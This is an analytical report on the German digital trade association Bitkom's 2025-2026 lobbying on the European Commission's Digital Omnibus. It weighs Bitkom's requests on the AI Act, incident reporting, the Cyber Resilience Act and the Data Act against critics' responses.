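# Bitkom's lobbying on the European Commission's Digital Omnibus, 2025 to 2026

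## What Bitkom is and how the Digital Omnibus began

Bitkom is the trade association of the German digital industry. In 2025 and 2026 it lobbied on the Digital Omnibus, a European Commission package to simplify EU rules on artificial intelligence, data, cybersecurity, privacy and digital identity. In EU usage, an omnibus is a proposal that amends several laws at once. The Commission presented this one in two parts on 19 November 2025. The AI Omnibus is now law as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, while the European Parliament and the Council of member-state governments are still negotiating the data omnibus. Bitkom had already set out its wishes in a short paper in June 2025 and a long one that October.

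### Members, money and registers

Bitkom's *Position Paper on the Call for Evidence on the Digital Omnibus*, its long paper of October 2025, says the association has more than 2,200 member companies, which turn over 200 billion euros a year in Germany and employ more than two million people. Of these companies, 82 percent have their headquarters in Germany, 8 percent elsewhere in the EU and 7 percent in the United States. Bitkom says its members include "almost all global players". The American share is roughly 150 companies, and it counts each company equally, whatever its revenue.

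According to Bitkom's first transparency report, *Transparenzbericht 2025* (2025), each full member has one vote in the general assembly, whatever its size or fee. Any member may also send people to the more than 100 committees that draft the association's positions. In mid-2025, executives from larger firms held the top offices. The president, Ralf Wintergerst, ran the security technology company Giesecke+Devrient, and the vice-presidents came from GFT, Telefónica Deutschland, Deutsche Telekom and Accenture.

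Bitkom has the number R000672 in the Lobbyregister, Germany's public register of those who lobby the federal government and the Bundestag, the federal parliament. Two versions of its entry, *Bitkom e.V* (2025) and *Bitkom e.V* (2026), cover successive financial years.

| | Entry of 7 November 2025 | Entry of 22 June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on lobbying | 4,980,001 to 4,990,000 euros (2024) | 5,150,001 to 5,160,000 euros (2025) |
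| Lobbying staff in full-time equivalents | 25.27 (2024) | 24.32 (2025) |
| Named lobbyists | 258 | 256 |
| Regulatory projects | 216 | 222 |

These sums cover work on everything from 6G networks to school funding, so they do not show what Bitkom spent on the omnibus. Bitkom put its own staff at 106 in 2025, so more than half of the listed lobbyists probably work elsewhere, mostly for member companies.

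Bitkom is listed in the EU Transparency Register under number 5351830264-31. This report has no information on its EU lobbying budget, its EU staff or any meetings with the Commission on the omnibus. The German figures can't be used instead, because the Lobbyregister covers contacts with Berlin. Bitkom did publish totals for 2024 across all levels of government. It reported 50 contacts with federal ministers and politicians of similar rank, including EU commissioners, and 869 conversations at the level below, which includes members of the Bundestag and the European Parliament and senior Commission officials. All of these took place before the call for evidence on the omnibus.

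### The AI Act before the omnibus

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, entered into force on 1 August 2024. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) distinguishes four levels of risk. The Act bans some practices, such as social scoring, and allows high-risk systems under strict conditions. Some systems carry only a transparency risk. The provider of a chatbot, for instance, must make sure people know they are dealing with a machine. Minimal-risk systems stay unregulated. A separate chapter covers general-purpose models, the large models behind products such as ChatGPT.

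An AI system can be high-risk because of its use or because of the product it belongs to. Annex III lists the uses, and a system that ranks job applicants or scores borrowers normally falls under it. Annex I lists EU product laws. If one of those laws requires an outside body to assess a product before sale, an AI system is high-risk when it is that product or a safety component of it.

The difference between the two sections of Annex I matters a good deal for Bitkom's case. In the original Act, Section A listed the laws on machinery, toys, medical devices and other goods. Their manufacturers had to meet the high-risk requirements directly, alongside the older product law. Section B listed the laws on cars, aircraft, trains and ships, where the requirements take effect only once the EU has written them into the sector's own rules.

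Most duties fall on the provider, the company that develops an AI system or has it developed and puts it on the market under its own name. The provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks, check the data used to train it, document how it works and assess its conformity before sale. The deployer, which uses the system professionally, has lighter duties, such as human oversight and, in certain cases, an assessment of the effects on fundamental rights. For example, when a bank uses a software company's program to screen job applications, the software company is the provider and the bank is the deployer.

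The Act states its requirements in general terms. For example, it requires an appropriate level of accuracy but gives no number. Harmonised standards have to supply the detail. The Commission requests them from two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, whose experts draft them by consensus. Once the EU's Official Journal lists a standard, a company that follows it has a "presumption of conformity", meaning that authorities assume its system meets the requirement the standard covers. A company may comply another way, but it must then demonstrate compliance itself.

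According to European Parliament Research, the Commission asked for these standards in May 2023 with a deadline of April 2025, then extended it to August 2025, and the standards bodies missed both deadlines. The first harmonised standard, on quality management for AI providers, came out only in October 2026. The high-risk requirements were due to apply on 2 August 2026 to the uses in Annex III and on 2 August 2027 to products under Annex I. In the autumn of 2025, companies with Annex III systems therefore had less than a year left and no harmonised standard to work from. The EU has since postponed both application dates.

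### The other laws in the package

Six more laws recur in Bitkom's papers. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) governs the processing of personal data and gives people rights over their data. The ePrivacy Directive protects the confidentiality of electronic communications and requires users' consent for most cookies. The Data Act gives users of connected products, from cars to industrial machines, access to the data they generate and makes switching between cloud providers easier.

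NIS2, the second directive on network and information security, requires organisations in important sectors such as energy and health to manage cyber risks and report significant incidents. The Cyber Resilience Act sets security requirements for products with digital elements and requires manufacturers to report vulnerabilities that attackers are already exploiting. The eIDAS Regulation covers electronic identification and trust services such as electronic signatures, and is the legal basis for the European Digital Identity Wallet.

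The laws overlap. If attackers steal patient records from a hospital, the hospital may have to file one report under NIS2 and another under the GDPR, to different authorities and on different forms. NIS2 and the ePrivacy Directive are directives, which each member state turns into national law in its own way, while the other four are regulations and apply directly. Part of Bitkom's complaint about uneven rules across Europe stems from this difference.

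### From the Draghi report to the June 2025 paper

Bitkom's *Position Paper on the Digital Omnibus Package* (2026) traces the Commission's simplification agenda to the political guidelines that Commission President Ursula von der Leyen issued in July 2024, well before the current US administration began its dispute over European digital law. Bitkom has some interest in this chronology, because it makes the package look less like a concession to Washington, but the order of events is correct. In September 2024 Mario Draghi, the former president of the European Central Bank, delivered his report on European competitiveness. The law firm Slaughter and May, in *Can Brussels change?* (2025), described the digital package as a direct response to one of the report's main findings, that overregulation keeps EU companies from innovating.

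In early 2025 the Commission turned this diagnosis into a programme through a strategy called the Competitiveness Compass and a communication titled *A Simpler and Faster Europe*. The main target was to cut administrative burdens by at least 25 percent overall and 35 percent for small and medium-sized companies, according to Pillsbury's *Digital Omnibus* (2025).

Bitkom first set out its position in June 2025, three months before the Commission called for evidence. It had also drafted a position on the earlier omnibus for sustainability rules before the Commission published its text. Bitkom's barely two-page *From Patchwork to Blueprint* (2025) lists five areas for action. On cybersecurity, Bitkom wanted "one incident, one report, one mechanism" and a stronger mandate for ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. On privacy, it asked the Commission to resolve conflicts between the GDPR and newer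 laws such as the AI Act and the Data Act. It cited its own survey, in which 70 percent of companies said they had halted innovation projects over privacy concerns. The paper does not give the sample or the question, and the halted projects may have had other problems as well.

The passage on the AI Act is the most specific. Bitkom asked for a delay of at least 24 months to the high-risk requirements, arguing that key standards were unlikely to be ready before December 2026. It also wanted the EU to treat all Annex I products as it already treated those in Section B, and to make the AI Act a maximum harmonisation law, so that rules for individual sectors could not go beyond it. The requests in the remaining two areas are vaguer. Bitkom wanted a more coherent framework for the data economy and more even enforcement among member states, with less gold-plating, the practice of adding national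 requirements on top of EU ones.

Much of this reads like a summary of grievances, with no draft amendments and little evidence. But it shows that by June 2025 Bitkom wanted the AI Act itself changed. The 2024 demands on the AI Act that Bitkom selected for its transparency report were for help with applying the existing law, through guidelines, codes of practice and standards.

### The call for evidence

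On 16 September 2025 the Commission opened a call for evidence, a consultation to which anyone may submit a paper before the Commission drafts its proposal. Respondents had four weeks, until 14 October. *Commission collects feedback to simplify rules on data, cybersecurity and artificial intelligence* (European Commission, 2025) invited research and best practices. The call followed three earlier consultations, on the planned Data Union Strategy, the revision of the Cybersecurity Act and the Apply AI Strategy. Roeder (2025) counted 718 responses to the three in total in *EU consultation on digital rules*, a Euronews opinion piece.

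Roeder lists five subjects in scope:

- the older data laws, namely the Data Governance Act, the regulation on the free flow of non-personal data and the Open Data Directive
- the cookie rules of the ePrivacy Directive
- the reporting of cybersecurity incidents
- the application of the AI Act
- aspects of the European Digital Identity Framework, which rests on eIDAS

The GDPR is missing from this list, and observers disagreed on what that meant. Stieffatre, in *European Commission launches work on its future ‘omnibus’ legislation*, reported for the news service Agence Europe that both the AI Act and the GDPR could be reopened for targeted amendments. Roeder thought the GDPR was outside the scope and called this a mistake, especially because Draghi had urged its reform only days before. The Commission had promised to "further explore the potential need for simplification measures" in data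 regulation without naming a law, which allowed both readings. Bitkom wrote in October that the Commission "seems to exclude" the GDPR and the Data Act.

European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of civil society organisations, feared that the package would go too far. In its *Consultation response to the European Commission’s call for evidence* (2025), EDRi warned that the omnibus could dismantle protections of fundamental rights, and rejected the word "simplification" for what it regarded as deregulation. Bitkom expressed the opposite worry in response to the same call, and neither group had a legal text to examine yet.

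### How the October paper circulated

Bitkom's second paper grew to 40 pages, with an annex that goes through conflicts between individual laws article by article. Its summary repeats the June passage on the AI Act almost word for word, but Bitkom now openly asked for amendments to the GDPR and for the inclusion of the Data Act. It also added digital identity as a sixth area, in line with the scope of the call.

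According to the German Lobbyregister's *Ambitionierte Ausgestaltung des Digitalen Omnibuspakets auf EU-Ebene* ("Ambitious Design of the Digital Omnibus Package at EU Level", 2025), Bitkom sent the paper to members of the Bundestag, the Chancellery and twelve federal ministries on 15 October 2025, a day after the call had closed. The ministries included those for digital affairs, economic affairs, justice, the interior, health and defence, but not transport, although the paper has a separate passage on cars.

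Bitkom had good reason to send a paper on EU law to Berlin, because the German government votes on such laws in the Council. One recipient, the digital minister Karsten Wildberger, visited Brussels that week and discussed an ambitious omnibus with Commission Vice-President Henna Virkkunen and Commissioner Michael McGrath, according to Table.Media's *Digital omnibus* (2025), dated 16 October. The timing alone is no evidence that Bitkom's paper shaped what he said there, since a minister's visit takes longer than a day to prepare and Bitkom's main requests had been public since June.

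The title presents the document as a response to the call for evidence, and Bitkom says that positions it files with the Commission appear automatically in its EU Transparency Register entry. Web searches turned up no matching submission on the Commission's consultation portal. One may exist, but its date and form are unconfirmed.

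## October 2025: what Bitkom asked for on the AI Act

Chapter 2 of the October paper covers the AI Act in six pages. Most of it comes from Bitkom's *AI Act Simplification* (2025), a longer paper that the association published in June, the same month as its two-page summary. In the June paper, Bitkom also asked to postpone the transparency duties (such as labelling AI-generated content), abolish the EU database of high-risk systems and end authorities' right to see source code. It left these requests out of the October chapter.

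The Civil Liberties Union for Europe (Liberties), a Berlin-based network of 21 national organisations, answered the same call for evidence and cited Bitkom's June paper. Liberties' *Digital Omnibus Simplification Must Not Be Tool for Deregulation* (2025) therefore objects to some requests that Bitkom did not repeat in October, above all the delay to the transparency duties.

### A delay of at least 24 months

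Bitkom asked the EU to postpone the AI Act's high-risk requirements, and the fines for breaking them, by at least 24 months. It did not state the new dates, but they can be calculated from the old ones.

| | Original date | With 24 months' delay | Time left if all standards were ready at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses in Annex III | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2028 | 19 months |
| Products under Annex I | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2029 | 31 months |

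Bitkom first argued that the standards were late. It cited internal estimates from the joint committee of CEN and CENELEC that the first standards would not be ready before mid-2026 and the full set not before the end of that year. Up to 35 standards were in preparation, and companies often need more than 12 months to comply with a single one. Bitkom also wanted guidance that would give companies time to correct good-faith breaches before they were penalised.

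Bitkom's forecast was right about the first standard almost to the month, and the full set will probably take longer than the earliest date it gave. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced the first standard, on quality management, in July 2026. It gained legal effect as a harmonised standard on 14 October, after the Commission cited it in the Official Journal, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. European Parliament Research reported a week later that the rest were still in development. The AI Omnibus later named the missing standards as a reason for postponement.

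The figures of 35 standards and 12 months have a weaker basis. Bitkom took both from *European AI Standards* (Kilian, Jäck and Ebel, 2025), which reports interviews with 23 organisations that had between five and about 4,000 employees. Most of the companies thought the August 2026 deadline impractical and estimated that applying one standard would take 12 months. Their example was ISO/IEC 27001, an established information security standard, because nobody had yet applied a finished AI Act standard. Some firms already under strict regulation, such as medical device makers, were more confident. The 35 standards were drafting projects at the standards bodies, so a given company may not need all of them, and it can work on several at once. Kilian sits on the board of the German AI Association and runs an AI testing company, which gives him a commercial interest in how the rules develop.

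The study only partly supports 24 months. Interviewees asked for a transition of at least two years, but *Making digital regulation work*, a summary on the OECD's AI website, put the time needed for one standard at six to 12 months and called for a delay of at least 12 months. For Annex I, Bitkom's own premises support a 12-month delay, which would have given manufacturers the same 19 months that Bitkom sought for Annex III. Bitkom offered no separate reason for the additional year.

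Liberties opposed any delay. It argued that a delay would let companies go on selling systems that had not passed the Act's checks, and would penalise providers who had prepared in time. It also called the appeal to missing standards "regrettable and frustrating", because it held industry mainly responsible for their lateness. Companies do have influence in the drafting committee, where Kilian and colleagues found large enterprises strongly represented and small ones largely absent. The standards expert Adam Leon Smith gives a less one-sided account, describing disputes over working methods, participation and governance, and a tension between speed and consensus. Even if Liberties is right about why the standards were late, a small provider with no seat on the committee still had no standard to follow.

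### Moving product rules out of the AI Act

Bitkom's request on Annex I would have changed the structure of the Act. Medical devices, such as software that searches scans for tumours, were in Section A, so both the AI Act and the Medical Devices Regulation applied to them directly. The Act provided for a single assessment, in which the outside body that checks the device would also check the AI requirements. Bitkom doubted that these bodies could do this, describing them as "neither clearly authorised nor equipped" for the task and already overstretched. It also said manufacturers could not tell whether the new AI standards would fit the existing standards for their products.

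Bitkom therefore wanted to merge the two sections and treat every product as the Act treated those in Section B. The EU would first write AI requirements into the law on medical devices, and the software's manufacturer would then follow only that law. The same would apply to a robot arm that uses AI to stop when a person comes near, with the requirements written into machinery law.

Bitkom called this merger a "more stable and controlled" way to introduce the rules. It would also have removed the fixed starting date, because Bitkom proposed no deadline for amending each sector's law. For some products, the delay could therefore have been longer than the 24 months.

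The paper's annex gives more specific grounds for the complaint. According to Bitkom, Rule 11 of the Medical Devices Regulation, which classifies software, requires an outside assessor to check medical software however harmless it is. The AI Act then treats any AI in that software as high-risk. Bitkom overstates this, since Rule 11 leaves some software in the lowest class, which manufacturers may certify themselves, but the rule does cover a lot of software that poses little danger. Bitkom also found that the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation define safety components differently. The AI Act regulates them as part of a product, while the Machinery Regulation also covers them separately. For both problems, the annex's column for possible solutions contains only the word "Open".

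The merger carried a risk for Bitkom's members because lawmakers in each sector could have added their own requirements. Bitkom therefore also wanted maximum harmonisation, which would stop delegated acts, implementing acts and technical specifications from going beyond the AI Act. In June, it had given examples from discussions on radio equipment and toys. It said some people had wrongly treated AI-based cybersecurity functions as safety components, or assumed that an outside assessment was compulsory where the law allowed an internal one. Maximum harmonisation normally sets minimum requirements as well as an upper limit, but Bitkom spelled out only the upper limit. The original Act only required the Commission to take the high-risk requirements into account when it wrote rules for Section B products, so the minimum would have been low.

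For cars, Bitkom went beyond Section B and asked the EU to remove automotive law from Annex I altogether, which would have ended the link between the AI Act and vehicle approval. It argued that EU type-approval law and the vehicle regulations of the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) already cover "all relevant aspects" of high-risk AI in driver assistance and autonomous driving. It said extra EU rules would duplicate paperwork and could depart from the UNECE system, creating trade barriers. The trade argument is plausible, because UNECE rules apply well beyond the EU. But the paper doesn't compare those rules with the AI Act's requirements on, say, training data or human oversight. Bitkom also described the Section B method as double regulation for carmakers, while recommending it to other industries as flexible.

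Liberties did not discuss the merger but defended the high-risk category in relation to Annex III, where it feared that wider exemptions would let tools that rank or score people escape oversight. Bitkom did not ask for such exemptions in its October chapter. For banks, which use AI for Annex III purposes such as credit scoring, Bitkom asked in its own annex for the "broadest possible recognition" of existing financial rules on data, documentation and cybersecurity.

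### Older products

Article 111(2) of the original Act exempted high-risk systems already on the market before the requirements applied, unless their design later changed significantly. Bitkom objected that this protects individual units, identified by serial number, and not the model. A scanner already sold could stay as it was, but an identical one sold after the deadline would need to comply in full. Bitkom warned that many proven products, especially in healthcare, might leave the EU market by August 2027 because compliance would cost more than they earn. It gave no figures and named no products.

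The paper contains two quite different versions of the remedy. In the main text, Bitkom wanted requirements related to development waived for any system whose development demonstrably began before 1 August 2024. The redrafted article in the annex would let companies go on selling systems already on the market before August 2026, or August 2027 for Annex I products, until they changed the design significantly. Only the main text's version would help a system begun in July 2024 and launched in 2028. The redraft alone would cover a system begun in 2025 and launched early in 2026, exempting it from nearly all of the Act's requirements until its design changed significantly. The redraft kept the August 2030 deadline for systems intended for public authorities.

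### Sandboxes and sensitive data

In a regulatory sandbox, a company tests an AI system under an authority's supervision. Under Article 57(7), the authority gives a successful participant written proof, which other authorities must take "positively into account" when they assess the system. Bitkom considered this too little benefit for the effort and asked for a presumption of conformity instead. Such a presumption puts the burden of proof on the authorities, as the European Commission notes in its guidance on standards.

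A presumption of conformity would probably make sandboxes more popular. But a harmonised standard provides that presumption after a Europe-wide drafting process, while a sandbox certificate would come from one authority's work with one company. Bitkom did not say how long the presumption should last or what should happen to it when the company updates the system.

Bitkom also made two requests about personal data. A provider that wants to know whether its recruitment software rejects more applicants from an ethnic minority needs data on ethnic origin, which the GDPR generally forbids it to process. Article 10(5) of the AI Act made an exception for providers of high-risk systems where the processing was "strictly necessary" to detect and correct bias, and required them to delete the data once they had corrected the bias. Bitkom wanted "strictly necessary" changed to "necessary", the word the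 GDPR uses, and an end to automatic deletion.

The objection to deletion is well founded, since bias can return when a system gets new users or an update, and a provider without the data would struggle to notice. But companies would then hold some of people's most sensitive data for years. In the annex, Bitkom also asked to extend the exception to generative AI and to systems that are not high-risk, with safeguards such as pseudonymisation and strict limits on how the data is used. It also suggested a narrow exception for sensitive data that developers need to make a system accurate, for instance in medicine.

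Article 59 lets companies in a sandbox reuse personal data they collected for another purpose, but only to develop systems that serve a substantial public interest in certain areas. Bitkom complained that this leaves out cybersecurity, defence, economic resilience, education, food safety and agriculture. These examples would justify a longer list, but Bitkom asked for the public interest condition to be removed. Companies could then reuse data they already hold to test and improve any AI system under "strong privacy safeguards", which Bitkom did not describe. For example, an online shop could use its customers' purchase histories to improve a system for targeted advertising.

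### Replacing the fundamental rights impact assessment

Bitkom misstated the present rule when it wrote that Article 27 requires providers of high-risk AI systems to assess the effects on fundamental rights. The Act places this duty only on some deployers, mainly public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or to price life and health insurance. A footnote in Bitkom's own paper comes much closer to the actual rule. The mistake affects the request, because Bitkom wanted "AI providers" to determine whether a data protection impact assessment was enough. For a credit-scoring system, the software company would then decide how the bank should fulfil the bank's own duty. Liberties also misstated the rule, writing as if the assessment covered every high-risk system in use.

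Bitkom acknowledged that one assessment examines the AI system and the other the processing of personal data, but argued that they overlap in practice and that doing both is redundant. The argument has some merit, since the GDPR also requires companies to consider risks to people's rights and freedoms, which can include discrimination. Article 27(4) already dealt with the overlap by letting the fundamental rights assessment complement an existing data protection assessment, but Bitkom wanted the data protection assessment to suffice unconditionally.

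How much people would lose depends on what Bitkom meant by "enhanced" data protection assessments, a term it used in its heading but didn't explain in the chapter. The annex refers to integrating the fundamental rights analysis into these assessments. People would lose little if deployers did that thoroughly, but deployers who filed the usual data protection form could leave out questions such as who oversees the system and where people can complain.

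Bitkom also asked the EU to delete the duty to notify the authority of the results, arguing that the GDPR has no such general duty. It also wanted to drop the questionnaire that the AI Office, the Commission's department for AI, was to develop. Liberties rejected the whole request. It argued that the assessments differ in form and scope, so doing one cannot excuse a deployer from the other. It defended notification and wanted civil society to help draft a demanding template for the questionnaire. Notification seems more important than the questionnaire, because without it an authority may never learn that an assessment exists.

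### Monitoring plans and compliant systems that pose a risk

Under the heading "Remove unnecessary provisions", Bitkom proposed deleting Articles 72(3) and 82. Article 72 requires providers to monitor high-risk systems after sale. Its third paragraph requires them to have a monitoring plan and the Commission to set a template for it. Bitkom argued that a template would not suit every system and that companies would have little say in its design. Deleting the whole paragraph would also remove the requirement to have a plan, although the general duty to monitor would remain.

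Article 82 covers high-risk systems that comply with the Act but still threaten health, safety, fundamental rights or another public interest (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 82*). If a national market surveillance authority evaluates a system and finds that this is the case, it requires the company to remove the risk within a set period. The company must correct all the affected systems it has made available in the EU. The member state informs the Commission and the other governments, and the Commission decides whether the measure was justified.

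For instance, a hospital might use a compliant triage system that turns out to underestimate heart attacks in women, a fault the standard's tests had missed. Without Article 82, the authority could use its AI Act powers only if it found a breach. If it found none, it would have to rely on other laws, such as those on medical devices, which do not cover every use of AI.

Bitkom feared that some countries would impose stricter demands than others, or that countries would copy one another's demands and gradually expand the Act. It called the Commission's oversight "vague and limited". The Commission has no fixed deadline for its decision, so a company could face a disputed order for some time. But the article does require the Commission to rule on each national measure, and corrections apply across the EU, which reduces the risk of different rules in different countries. Similar clauses are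 common in EU product law. A fixed deadline for the Commission would have addressed much of Bitkom's concern while still letting authorities act on a known danger. Liberties raised no objection on either article. It defended Article 73, on reporting serious incidents, against other industry groups that wanted to merge it with GDPR reporting.

### The survey behind the chapter

Bitkom opened its AI chapter by stating that 93 percent of German companies affected by the AI Act consider the effort of implementing it rather high or very high. The figure comes from a telephone survey of 604 companies with at least 20 employees, which Bitkom's research company carried out in July and early August 2025. Interviewers spoke to the person responsible for AI or digital technology at each company.

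Only 138 of these companies, those that considered themselves affected, answered the question on effort, according to Bitkom's *Künstliche Intelligenz in Deutschland* (2026), the full report on the survey. Of the 138, 49 percent rated the effort "very high" and 44 percent "rather high". The stated error margin of four percentage points applies to the full sample. For 138 companies, the same calculation gives about eight points, which still leaves a large majority rating the effort as high.

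The more serious limitation is that the 93 percent almost entirely reflects the views of companies that use AI (deployers), whose duties are lighter, while most of Bitkom's requests concern providers and manufacturers. According to Bitkom's press release on the results, *Durchbruch bei Künstlicher Intelligenz* (2025), 23 percent of all companies expected the Act to affect them as users of AI and 1 percent as providers. Another 30 percent were still checking, and 11 percent had not looked at the Act at all.

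The respondents may also have misclassified their AI systems. About 70 percent of the affected companies expected to have at least one high-risk system, and only 2 percent expected none. Yet among companies that use AI, 88 percent used it for customer contact and 57 percent for marketing and communication, which are not usually high-risk uses. Only 14 percent used it in human resources, which often is. The affected companies may differ from AI users in general, but some had probably classified ordinary chatbots as high-risk. Such mistakes would support Bitkom's call for clearer guidance more than its call to change the law.

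The survey did not cover money or working hours, but Kilian and colleagues collected some cost estimates from the companies they interviewed. AI providers expected to spend about 100,000 euros a year on compliance staff, legal technology firms reported annual costs of 200,000 to 300,000 euros, and one medical technology company put certification alone at more than 200,000 euros. Those amounts would be a heavy burden for a start-up with fewer than 20 employees. Although they come from only a handful of firms, they are better evidence for Bitkom's case than the 93 percent.

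## October 2025: what Bitkom asked for on cybersecurity, data, privacy and digital identity

Bitkom's October paper has six pages on cybersecurity, as many as on the AI Act. It has two pages each on data and privacy and one on digital identity, though many of the specific requests on data and privacy are in the annex. *Response to the Commission's call for evidence for the Digital Omnibus* (2025), by the Vienna digital rights group epicenter.works, takes the opposite view on privacy but is close to Bitkom's position on parts of incident reporting and digital identity.

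### One attack, three laws

Bitkom's principle for cybersecurity was "one incident, one report, one mechanism". Suppose a mid-sized German company makes home security cameras and, as an electronics manufacturer, falls under NIS2. Attackers exploit a flaw in the cameras' login, break into the company's servers, shut down its service and copy customers' addresses and videos.

The company must report the disruption under NIS2, and its first warning must indicate whether the attack looks malicious or could affect other countries. The flaw in the camera falls under the Cyber Resilience Act, which sets separate deadlines. Article 33 of the GDPR requires the company to report the stolen data to the supervisory authority within 72 hours where feasible, unless a risk to people is unlikely. The table lists the reports each law always requires in such a case.

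| Law | Recipient | Current deadlines | Bitkom's deadlines |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIS2 | National computer security incident response team (CSIRT) or another competent authority | Warning within 24 hours, notification within 72 hours, final report one month after the notification | Warning within 48 hours, final report one month after the incident ends |
| Cyber Resilience Act | CSIRT and ENISA, the EU cybersecurity agency, through one platform | Warning within 24 hours, notification within 72 hours, final report 14 days after a fix is available | Notification within 72 hours, final report 14 days after a fix |
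| GDPR | Data protection authority | Notification within 72 hours | No change |

The GDPR also requires the company to inform its customers when the risk to them is high, as the legal guide *Personal Data Breach (Data Breach)* explains, and videos from inside people's homes would probably qualify. The Cyber Resilience Act has its own duty to warn affected users, reproduced in Springlex's *Reporting obligations of manufacturers* (2024). Bitkom did not ask to change either duty.

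Bitkom described NIS2 reporting as a five-step system and wanted three steps. Of the five, an interim update is required only if the authority requests one, and a progress report only if the incident is still going on when the final report is due. Bitkom's three steps also include the update on request, so its proposal would cut the compulsory reports from three to two. Across all three laws, the camera maker would file five reports instead of seven, including three instead of five in the first 72 hours.

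Under NIS2, the company would no longer send the 72-hour notification, which contains a first assessment of the damage and, where available, technical traces of the attack. Bitkom's early warning would cover only basics such as the company's name and the visible effects. The change would matter most in a long incident. If the company needed four months to remove the attackers, it would not have to report anything between the second day and the fifth month unless the authority asked. Current law requires the 72-hour notification and a progress report about a month later.

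Bitkom argued that companies know too little after 24 hours and that preliminary reports take staff away from fighting the attack. That is a fair objection to detailed reports, but the NIS2 early warning requires very little information, and Bitkom's own version is short enough to write in a day. An early warning also helps the company, because the CSIRT must respond, within 24 hours where possible, and give advice if the company requests it. When attackers are exploiting a flaw in a product, a delayed report could also harm other customers who own the same product.

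Bitkom's proposed deadlines also conflict with its call for harmonised timelines. NIS2 and the Cyber Resilience Act already share their first two deadlines, 24 and 72 hours. Bitkom would have moved the first deadline to 48 hours under NIS2 and 72 hours under the Cyber Resilience Act. The camera maker could still file a single report for both, but it would have to do so within 48 hours.

### The ENISA portal

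The single portal is the stronger part of the proposal. Manufacturers already had to use a platform run by ENISA for reports under the Cyber Resilience Act, and Bitkom wanted companies to use it for NIS2 reports as well. The platform would forward each report to the right national authorities and handle their follow-up questions. The authorities would keep all their powers. Companies could log in with the European Digital Identity Wallet. Until the portal was ready, each member state would set up its own single contact point.

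Bitkom was less clear about which laws the portal should cover. In one passage it mentions only NIS2 and the Cyber Resilience Act, so the camera maker would still report the stolen data separately. In another it calls for a portal covering six laws, including the GDPR, the AI Act and the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which covers IT risks at banks and other financial firms. In the annex, Bitkom also favours a joint notification under NIS2 and the GDPR.

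epicenter.works supported standard forms and a single contact point, but opposed any reduction in what companies must report: "fewer reports mean less security". The slogan goes too far, since a second copy of the same facts adds no security. But it is a good objection to dropping the 72-hour notification, which contains facts that the first warning does not. The two organisations could have agreed on a portal that kept the existing content and deadlines.

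Bitkom also complained that countries apply NIS2 differently, which a portal would not solve. It said 13 member states had not yet written the directive into national law, and countries disagreed on whether minor activities, such as generating a little solar power or running charging points for employees, bring a company under the rules. It wanted full harmonisation of scope, deadlines and requirements, and a single registration for each corporate group.

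Bitkom overstated part of the problem when it wrote that companies must report in every member state where they operate. Under NIS2, most companies answer to the country where they are established, and cloud providers to the country of their main establishment. Providers of public telecoms networks and services do answer to each country they serve. A group with subsidiaries in several countries may also have to report in each of them.

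### Products under the Cyber Resilience Act

Under the Cyber Resilience Act, manufacturers were due to start reporting exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents on 11 September 2026. Bitkom wanted to move this to 11 December 2027, when the rest of the Act applies. It pointed out that the standards for handling vulnerabilities were due on 30 August 2026, less than two weeks before reporting was due to begin, and that the duty also covered old products.

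The argument about standards is stronger for the Act's design and maintenance requirements than for reporting. A manufacturer does not need a finished standard to tell ENISA about an attack it knows of, although one would help it set up internal procedures. The worry about old products is also partly overstated. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes in *CRA reporting obligations* that manufacturers need not search their past products for flaws, because the reporting duty depends on what they know.

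Bitkom also wanted monitoring and reporting to end three to five years after a manufacturer stops supporting a product. Commission guidance of July 2026 confirmed that reporting continues after support ends. This makes sense because a device may stay in use for years after its updates stop, and a warning is then its owners' only protection.

Bitkom proposed exempting technically simple, "inherently benign products" that cannot pose a cybersecurity risk. The exemption would be modelled on EU rules for machinery and electromagnetic compatibility. Bitkom's examples were analogue-to-digital converters and electric toothbrushes whose only digital interface is a USB charging port. The toothbrush is a doubtful example, because the Act applies only to products with a data connection, and a port that only supplies power doesn't provide one. A clear exemption could still spare manufacturers paperwork,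 but it would need to depend on what a product can do rather than how harmless it looks, since even a cheap sensor on a company's network can give attackers a way in.

Bitkom also asked for joint assessments under the Cyber Resilience Act (CRA) and the AI Act. Article 12 of the CRA already provides part of this, since a high-risk AI product that demonstrably meets the CRA's cybersecurity requirements counts as meeting those of the AI Act. Bitkom wanted compliance with the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements to count under the CRA too.

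### Why Bitkom wanted the Data Act included

The call for evidence left out the Data Act, which had begun to apply only on 12 September 2025. Bitkom argued that the Commission could not simplify data law as a whole without covering the Act, its most important recent addition. There was almost no experience with the Act yet, so most of the problems in the annex are conflicts Bitkom expected from reading the text.

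The first group of requests concerns refusals to share data. A factory owner might ask the manufacturer of a packaging machine for the machine's operating data. The manufacturer may withhold trade secrets if the two cannot agree on how to protect them, or refuse if disclosure would very probably cause it serious economic damage. In both cases it must give the factory owner written reasons and notify the national authority. Similar notification rules cover refusals on safety grounds and refusals to share data requested for a third party, such as a repair firm.

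Bitkom wanted to delete these notifications. It argued that authorities could not process so many reports and could already demand information after a complaint. The factory owner would still get written reasons for a trade-secret refusal and could still complain. But small customers often don't complain about a large supplier, and without notifications an authority might not notice that one manufacturer refuses nearly everyone. A yearly summary from each company would have reduced the paperwork while still giving authorities that information.

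Two of the duties on the same list apply only on request, according to the Data Act's text on EUR-Lex. Under Article 8(3), a company that suspects discrimination can make a reasoned request for information showing that it got the same terms as others. Under Article 20(2), a public body that pays for data can ask how the supplier calculated the price. Bitkom's argument about a flood of unprompted reports therefore does not justify deleting these two duties.

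Bitkom also wanted to delete Article 9(7), which requires a manufacturer that charges another company for data to explain the basis of the price in enough detail for the buyer to check that it is reasonable. Bitkom argued that the manufacturer and the buyer are often competitors. For example, a carmaker and a parts supplier may both sell data-based repair services and buy storage from the same cloud providers. If the carmaker reveals what it pays for storage, it may break the competition rules against sharing purchase prices with a rival, but a court may find its price excessive if it doesn't.

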